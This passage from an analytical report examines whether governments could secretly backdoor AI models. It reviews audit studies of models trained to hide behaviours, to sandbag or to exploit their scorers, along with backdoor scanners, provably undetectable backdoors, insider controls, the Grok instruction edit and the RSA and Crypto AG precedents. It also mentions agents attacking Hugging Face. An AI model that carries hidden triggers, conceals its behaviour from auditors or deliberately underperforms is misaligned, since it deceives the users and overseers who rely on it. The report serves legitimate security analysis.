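Researchers have since tried a wider range of triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors triggered by who is speaking, and it cites work on others triggered by strings scattered through a conversation or by a customer fine-tuning the model. A saboteur might therefore not need to know the name of a secret project inside the ministry if something else about the ministry's requests was distinctive. But other people would also accidentally set off a looser trigger, and any of them might report it.

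### How often auditors find hidden behaviour

Researchers test audits by having one group train a model to hide something and another try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, while the others also had its weights and training data. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

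Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to disclose it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another made the model treat users differently according to their employer, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58% with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, average success across all the tools was 22.2%. The investigator used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might do better. Every model in the test had a hidden behavior, so these figures do not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model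 that had none.

Tools that examined the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights, did worse than the best prompting tools. But those prompting tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish an answer that the investigator had begun. Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this, while many hosted services restrict it.

Lamerton and Roger come closest to testing the kind of change a state might want. They trained three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action on a politician's behalf. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would help that politician, and in no more than 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

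Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never detected the loyalty with a fixed set of prompts, even when they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician, their best detection rate was 17%. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did little better. When told everything about the loyalty, it drew out the behaviour, but some models that had not been trained to be loyal also gave answers that looked loyal, which made the results hard to interpret.

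A ministry that suspected Washington of secretly changing a model could make a good guess about who benefited, but it would still have to guess what the change made the model do and under what condition.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of conversations. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of three was. These counts are tiny, and a careful attacker might write examples that looked harmless. The check also requires the training data, which normally only the developer has, so users worried about the developer would still have to trust it.

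### Scanning open weights

People who hold a model's weights can also scan them for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner in February that relies on a model's tendency to memorise the examples used to plant its backdoor. The right prompts make the model reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then checks whether a suspected trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

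Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of correctly clearing all 13. The rate matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on a download site had a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 500 clean models.

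Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Insecure code varies from one request to the next, which makes it harder to catch, so the scanner would be weakest against the sabotage the ministry fears. The scanner also cannot examine a model available only through an API.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second model, made that output stand out. It also revealed censorship of certain topics in an open Qwen model.

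In two papers from November 2026, scans for backdoors raised false alarms on clean models. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* caught every planted backdoor but also flagged two of six clean models, only because their training had adjusted the weights in smaller steps. A correction removed both errors. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a scan of three backdoored and five clean models rated clean ones "suspicious".

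The first of these scanners uses known clean models as the baseline for what counts as abnormal. If a developer had put a backdoor into every version it released, a ministry might have no clean version for comparison.

| Test | What it examined | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour | 35.5% of runs by chatting, 58% with the best tool | Not measured |
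| Lamerton and Roger, fixed prompts | Loyalty to one politician | 0% without knowing the politician, at most 17% knowing | None on three untrained models |
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | 36 of 41 | None of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Backdoors in small models | All | 2 of 6 before a correction, none after |

### Backdoors that nobody could feasibly detect

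Better scanners may not be enough, because some backdoors are provably infeasible to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers a model that does well on every test the bank runs, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

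Their first method uses digital signatures, which computers use to prove that a message is genuine. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can make one. The doctored model checks each application for a hidden signature and behaves normally unless it finds one. An auditor who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and cryptographers believe this would take impossibly long. The method works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). An auditor with the model's files might still notice the part that checks signatures.

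The second method withstands even that inspection. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but rigs the random numbers the procedure uses. An auditor can then examine the weights, the data and even the random numbers, and still have no feasible way to tell the rigged model from an honest one.

The second proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer program, which experts widely believe but nobody has proved. It also covers only particular kinds of simple network, not the large language models behind ChatGPT or Claude, so Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that those models could contain an undetectable backdoor. If their assumptions hold, though, no practical test can catch every backdoor in every kind of model.

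Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor created only through poisoned training examples cannot be kept secret the way a cryptographic key can. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the same rule.

In practice, the defender may not have any examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result is also about working out the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover changes made directly to the weights or to the random numbers used in training. A developer's own staff might be able to make those changes, but an outsider who plants text on the web cannot, so a state that worked through the developer could hide a backdoor better than one that poisoned public data.

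Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This suits a customer who already knows how to train the model and is renting computing power, but a foreign ministry buying from OpenAI does not know how to train the model. The customer could instead train the finished model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that.

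### Is an open-weight or a hosted model the easier target?

A hosted model is a much easier target than open weights if the state wants to affect one customer, because the provider can alter only that customer's version, while a backdoor in open weights goes to everyone. The provider can also restore the original after a week, which would leave the customer with only a record of the altered version's answers.

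A targeted backdoor in open weights could still be very hard to find, but anyone who saved the file can keep examining it for years as detection methods improve. To stay hidden, a backdoor planted in 2026 would also have to remain undetected by the methods of 2030. If one researcher found it, others could confirm it on their own copies. With a hosted model, outsiders can no longer run tests once the provider retires it.

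The difference is smaller for a broad change, such as a slight tilt in how a model discusses American foreign policy. A hosted model is still somewhat easier to alter, because the provider can adjust the tilt or undo it if people complain. But researchers and journalists would get the altered version too, and each relevant question they asked would give them some evidence. Suppose the change made a model take one side in 55% of its answers instead of 50%. A researcher would need roughly 1,600 answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting this, and collecting them would cost little.

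That comparison requires the earlier version. For an open-weight model, the researcher can download it or use a saved copy. For a hosted model, the provider may have withdrawn it, and older answers are useful only if somebody happened to ask the right questions. Even a clear result would not reveal the cause. CrowdStrike measured a pattern in the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote, but thought it was probably an unintended effect of its political training. A state that made a broad change would therefore be more likely to be noticed, but could more easily deny that the change was deliberate.

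### How many employees would have to know?

Changing the standing instructions for one account might take only one person, or two if a colleague has to approve the change. The reviewer would see the text, and an instruction to write insecure code would be hard to disguise. Training a second copy of the model and routing one customer to it would probably take several people. More staff handle the weights of a public model before release, including those who prepare the data, run the training and test the result. Most of them would not have to be told about the change, but it would stay hidden only if they failed to notice it, and the audits above suggest they might.

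The usual internal controls would help in different ways:

- **Code review.** Another engineer reads a change before it takes effect. This works well for a few lines of instructions, but much less well for 250 documents among many millions.
- **Access logs.** These record who changed what, but somebody has to read them and understand what they mean. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.
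- **Multi-person approval.** This stops someone acting alone, but not two people who cooperate. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people, mainly to prevent theft. A rule about copying weights does not necessarily govern who can add training examples or edit a system prompt.

The laboratories publish little about how these controls work in practice or how often staff get around them, so outsiders cannot say exactly how many people a secret change would require.

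Controls of this kind also depend on management wanting to prevent the change. If managers had agreed to make it for the state, they could approve it themselves and tell most of the staff that it was a trial for one customer. Only a few people, perhaps those with security clearances, would need to know the real purpose. An engineer might still notice that the trial made the customer's code worse and ask why.

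Keeping the secret would become harder with time. Developers replace their models every few months, and a change to one version would not carry over to the next unless it was in training data or a base model that they reused. Otherwise, someone would have to make the change again, perhaps with a different team, while people who knew about it left for other companies. A handful of employees might keep a week-long operation against one ministry secret, but maintaining a backdoor in every new model for years would take far more cooperation or luck.

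### The edit to Grok's instructions

The unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 is the best public example of an insider altering a live system. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, xAI's controls failed twice in about three months.

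Users noticed the May edit quickly because Grok brought up white South Africans in public replies to unrelated questions. By the next day it seemed to be answering normally, and xAI had published its explanation. The company promised further checks on employees who edit Grok's instructions and began publishing those instructions.

Publishing a model's instructions can help people notice a broad change. In July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). But readers of the published instructions cannot tell whether every account receives the same ones or whether the company has changed the model's weights.

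The quick discovery in May is poor evidence that users would catch a less obvious change, because the edited instructions made Grok repeat an inflammatory claim to strangers in public. If the edit had made Grok recommend slightly weaker security settings to one company, nobody else would have seen the answers, and the company might have taken them for ordinary mistakes. A list of known incidents cannot be used to estimate how common unnoticed changes are. xAI does not appear to have named the employee who edited the instructions, so outsiders cannot check whether that person acted alone.

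## Do past cases and the public record justify suspicion of US models?

Users who cannot reliably test a model for hidden changes may instead judge it by how the US government has treated other products. Edward Snowden's warning about OpenAI owed much of its force to that history. The sceptic's argument runs roughly like this:

1. US intelligence agencies have used their ties with companies to weaken products that foreigners trusted.
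2. They now have similar ties with AI developers.
3. They still have the same motive.
4. Foreign users should therefore distrust US models.

RSA and Crypto AG are the best-known examples of companies that sold weakened products. The agencies influenced them in different ways, and today's AI developers resemble RSA much more than Crypto AG.

### RSA's default setting

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers behind a secret key can work out the key. In the early 2000s the NSA developed a random-number generator called Dual EC. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how the generator's back door works.

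The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. It holds a secret number s, outputs most of s × Q, and uses s × P to make its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then d × (s × Q) = s × P, so that person can take one output, try the few possibilities for its missing part, and predict every later output. Nobody else can feasibly calculate d from P and Q.

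In October 2004 a cryptographer at NIST, the US standards agency, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that there was another way to generate Q but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea". That method would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret number d. NIST adopted Dual EC as a standard in June 2006 anyway. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door, but NIST kept the standard because it had no evidence that anyone held d.

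By then RSA, an American security company, had made Dual EC the default in BSafe, a toolkit that other firms built into their products. Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that set this default. His sources were two people familiar with the contract. The $10 million was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned in the previous year.

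According to GeekWire, RSA responded on 22 December 2013 by "categorically" denying that it had signed a secret contract to use a generator it knew was flawed. It said it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in the field, and had relied on NIST's judgement after 2007. The statement did not mention the $10 million. Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, thought RSA probably had not known about the flaw when it signed, but found no good explanation for why it kept the default after 2007. Several of the current and former employees Menn interviewed said officials had misled the company.

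If Menn's sources are right, the contract got Dual EC into the products of RSA's customers. This worked partly because the NSA had also influenced the standards bodies, which made the generator look respectable. RSA's own staff, perhaps in good faith, installed a component the NSA had designed, so the agency did not need a director on RSA's board or a recruited engineer.

The possible flaw became public about three years after RSA chose the default, but the evidence that the NSA had planted it and the report of the payment emerged only after nine years. Some of the relationship was never secret. In March 2006, RSA announced that the NSA had selected BSafe for a classified project, as Computerworld noted. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* points out that RSA had not really hidden the default either.

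### Crypto AG's secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it. Their main evidence was an internal CIA history, which the Post describes in detail in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. GPDel, a Swiss parliamentary oversight body, also obtained the history. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), finds no reason to doubt that the document is authentic, though some of the document's details about Switzerland are wrong.

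The Americans gained control in stages:

- **1951.** Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner with his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The Americans were to compensate him for lost sales.
- **1960.** The CIA paid Hagelin $855,000 to renew the agreement, and added a retainer of $70,000 a year.
- **1967.** Crypto launched an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Hagelin's company knew how to build mechanical machines and needed outside help with circuits.
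- **1970.** The CIA and West Germany's BND bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid the purchase through a law firm in Liechtenstein.

The NSA was rigging Crypto's machines three years before the agencies bought the company. Money, friendship and the company's lack of expertise were enough for this. Ownership kept the arrangement going after Hagelin, because the agencies could then decide whom the company hired and which products it sold to which customers. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement, and he also ran the company day to day. This lends some support to the view that a board seat alone would be of little use to an agency that wanted to change a product.

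Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. The agencies wanted the rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". They also wanted any flaw that was discovered to be easy to pass off as human error. The company's engineers kept finding flaws anyway. One apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another, Mengia Caflisch, designed a very strong algorithm, and 50 secure machines using it had come off the production line before managers noticed. In 1979 the agencies recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation made it hard for the engineers to challenge the designs he brought them.

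Some outsiders learned the truth long before 2020. Swiss military intelligence knew from 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto, but did not tell its ministers. A salesman arrested by Iran in 1992 told Swiss journalists about his suspicions, and The Baltimore Sun exposed part of the NSA's role in 1995. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, thought experts had known about the rigging for years and only the documents were new. But the documents came out 53 years after the first NSA-designed machine. Before then, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts over the suspicions, while Iran went back to buying Crypto's machines almost immediately.

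### How similar are the ties with AI developers?

Both cases support the claim about the past, though the evidence is stronger for Crypto AG than for the payment to RSA. How relevant they are to OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how closely those companies' national security ties resemble Crypto AG's and RSA's.

There is no sign that an intelligence agency secretly owns any of the large American AI developers, and a controlling stake would be hard to hide in companies with so many well-known investors. Their position is more like that of RSA, a trusted American supplier with foreign users and an openly acknowledged government contract. The AI developers already build different versions for different customers, as Crypto did, although they do so openly.

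The NSA's payment to RSA also shows a weakness in the argument that defence money is too small to matter. The Pentagon's known agreements are tiny compared with each developer's revenue. The NSA's money was a large part of one RSA division's income, but RSA as a whole earned far more than that division. A developer's government sales team may likewise care a great deal about a contract that matters little to the chief executive. The team would still have to persuade the people who train the public model, who have other customers to think about.

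A model is a less reliable tool for a spy than Dual EC because its behaviour is statistical. Someone who knew d could predict the generator's output every time, but a behaviour planted in a model may appear only some of the time, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models. However, occasional insecure code from a model looks like an ordinary mistake, which is the kind of cover Crypto's owners wanted.

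The comparison is also weaker because developers update models often. A flaw planted in a model may last only until the next version, whereas an embassy might keep a rigged machine for decades.

AI developers' public resistance to the government offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic has sued the Pentagon, but its resistance in 2026 is good evidence only about the people who run it now, and weaker evidence about whoever runs it in 2036. RSA also once fought the government in public. In the 1990s it played a leading part in blocking an NSA plan to require a special chip that would have made spying easier, yet about a decade later it made the NSA's generator its default. Many of the employees Menn interviewed blamed the company's move away from pure cryptography.

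A developer could also be deceived into compromising its own model. If the NSA offered it poisoned examples for teaching models to write safer code, the developer might accept them and unknowingly train in a backdoor. It could reduce this risk by treating government data with the same suspicion as text from the public web.

Dual EC also bears on government testing. RSA relied on NIST, but NIST's own cryptographer had relied on the NSA. In one draft of the standard, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from the NSA's mathematicians, among others. The NSA now takes part in the work of CAISI, which belongs to NIST. CAISI does not supply parts for models, which is an important difference. Still, its approval should not much reassure a foreign ministry that is worried about the NSA.

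### Do the agencies still have a motive?

US intelligence agencies still want to read foreign communications, but they may have less need to alter a product to do it. If a ministry encrypts a message before sending it, the NSA has to break the encryption to read it. But if the ministry types the same text into ChatGPT, it sends that text to an American company, and the NSA might be able to get it from the company with a surveillance directive. Altering the model would mainly help an agency reach things the ministry never typed, such as files on the ministry's own network.

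Altering a model can also be riskier for the United States than planting the back door in Dual EC was. Only someone who knew d could use that back door, so the NSA could weaken a product that Americans also used and hope that nobody else would benefit. But if a model is altered to write flawed code, anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it.

The US would still have a motive to target its allies. West German officials complained that the CIA wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone it could deceive, and the targets included NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy.

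### What people have alleged about released US models

The court records, company statements and press reports on the developers' government ties document no case in which anyone altered a released US model for an intelligence purpose, though they include some accusations that come close.

The most serious case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 8 July 2026, China's government-run National Vulnerability Database warned that the tool contained a "security backdoor". According to Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, versions released between April and June could send a user's location and identity to remote servers without consent. The claim had first appeared in a Reddit post, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had told its staff to stop using the tool before the warning.

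Anthropic did not deny that the code existed. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, called it an experiment that the company had launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). He promised that the next release would remove it. Anthropic also said that users in China had never been allowed to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, thought the Chinese regulator was right about the facts, and said the tool could recognise users in China and put hidden marks into its system prompts (translated in Charter97, 2026, *Китай бьет тревогу по поводу западного искусственного интеллекта*).

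So an American developer secretly added a feature aimed at users in one country. But the feature was in the program around the model, not in Claude's weights, and none of these reports claims that an intelligence agency asked for it. Anthropic's commercial explanation is plausible because it had been accusing Chinese laboratories of copying Claude since February. The NSA also has an interest in preventing this copying, and in September it joined the FBI and CISA in a public warning about Chinese distillation, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. That shared interest is a reason to ask whether the agency knew about the experiment, but it is not evidence that it did.

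Other Chinese warnings allege less. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers about privacy breaches and illegal data trading through relay services, the grey-market platforms that pass requests from China to foreign models, according to Jiang (2026), *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. In September the minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous advance in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chinese intelligence has not announced finding a planted flaw in a US model, though it might prefer to keep such a discovery quiet.

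Neither Emil Michael's warning about backdoors in Claude nor the new filter on Fable 5 is a case of a developer letting the state alter a released model. Michael was accusing Anthropic of disloyalty to the Pentagon, and Anthropic announced the filter as a safety measure.

None of these sources reports a specific claim by a security researcher or former employee that a US agency had altered a released model. They mostly cover the Pentagon dispute, government testing and Chinese warnings, so they may well omit a less prominent allegation or one from another government.

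### How much the absence of a case shows

The public record doesn't show much yet. OpenAI's first Pentagon contract was about 18 months old in December 2026. If OpenAI had made a secret side agreement at the same time, and it took as long to come out as the NSA's reported payment to RSA, the public would learn of it in 2034.

Suppose a ministry initially sees a 10% chance that a US agency has altered a released model. If such a change had only a 20% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of a public case should lower the ministry's estimate to about 8%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 2%. The chance of exposure might be close to 80% for a broad change to how a popular model answers everyone, because so many people could notice it. For a change aimed at one ministry, it is probably closer to 20%, or lower.

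We cannot infer from RSA and Crypto AG how long secrets of this kind usually last, because operations that were never exposed are missing from the sample. The two cases do suggest that technical warnings can come long before documents surface. Researchers described the weakness in Dual EC six years before the leaks, and Crypto's engineers were complaining in the 1970s. A credible technical warning about a US model would therefore be worth taking seriously even without a leaked contract. But Dual EC was a published standard that anyone could study, unlike a hosted model.

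### Is distrust reasonable?

A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody should need a proven case before being suspicious. Crypto AG's customers who wanted proof had to wait until 2020. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves by never buying its machines, because they suspected its ties to the West.

A defender of US models can answer that the same reasoning would rule out American phones, chips and operating systems, and then the products of every other country with a capable intelligence service. Two cases establish that US agencies sometimes plant flaws in products, but not how often, and American companies have sold thousands of products abroad in which nobody has found one. Avoiding the best models also has a downside, especially if they are better at finding the accidental flaws that any spy could use.

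Both replies seem right, and the weight each deserves depends on the user. A ministry that protects diplomatic messages is the kind of customer Crypto's owners targeted, and such a ministry would be unwise to let a hosted American model write its encryption software without independent checks. A schoolteacher who uses the same model to plan lessons has much less reason to worry. The history does not show that anyone has altered the model in either case.

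The Swiss oversight body was stricter about encryption, calling it irresponsible to buy from foreign suppliers. It believed that the Swiss government itself had never received weak machines from Crypto, and thought it important that officials could check or even influence the designs. They could do this only with suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland. Few countries could follow that advice for advanced AI models, because few can build them.

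### The standard for Chinese models

American lawmakers already reason much like the sceptic when the supplier is Chinese. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill has gone to a House committee. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a broader ban, covering any federal use of Chinese-developed AI. Neither account mentions any requirement to find a hidden flaw in a model first.

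An earlier proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, explicitly judged models by who controlled them. It would have created a list of banned models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a model could come off the list if someone proved that a foreign adversary did not control it, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025). Evidence that the model behaved well would not have been enough to remove it.

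Gottheimer's case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 also resembles China's later complaint about Claude Code. He pointed to DeepSeek's links with the Chinese government and to what its software might collect from Americans. A security company had reported hidden code in DeepSeek's service that could connect American users to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company (Fortune, 2025). In both cases, officials treated a complaint about the software around a model as a reason to distrust the supplier.

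There are good reasons to treat the US and China somewhat differently. Anthropic took its own government to court and partly won, which is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing. China openly regulates the political content of its models, which may have caused the weaknesses CrowdStrike found in code written by DeepSeek-R1. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, went further, telling Congress that AI from authoritarian countries would be "imbued with authoritarianism", according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). He may be right, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers.

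These differences help Americans more than foreigners. American courts protected Anthropic's rights, but they probably would not do as much for a foreign ministry that the NSA had targeted. Independent US courts also did not stop RSA from making Dual EC its default or the CIA from owning Crypto.

The focus on open-weight models is technically odd, because they are the easiest for an agency to check. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen called in November 2026 for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and warned that future versions might acquire functions that normal security tests miss. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to US models.

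A government can reasonably set stricter rules for its own computers than for everyone else's. As MeriTalk describes it, the FIREWALL Act would not stop private American companies from using Chinese models, which Airbnb and DoorDash already use. An American official who supports the bill would have little reason to object if another country kept Claude and ChatGPT off its diplomats' computers.
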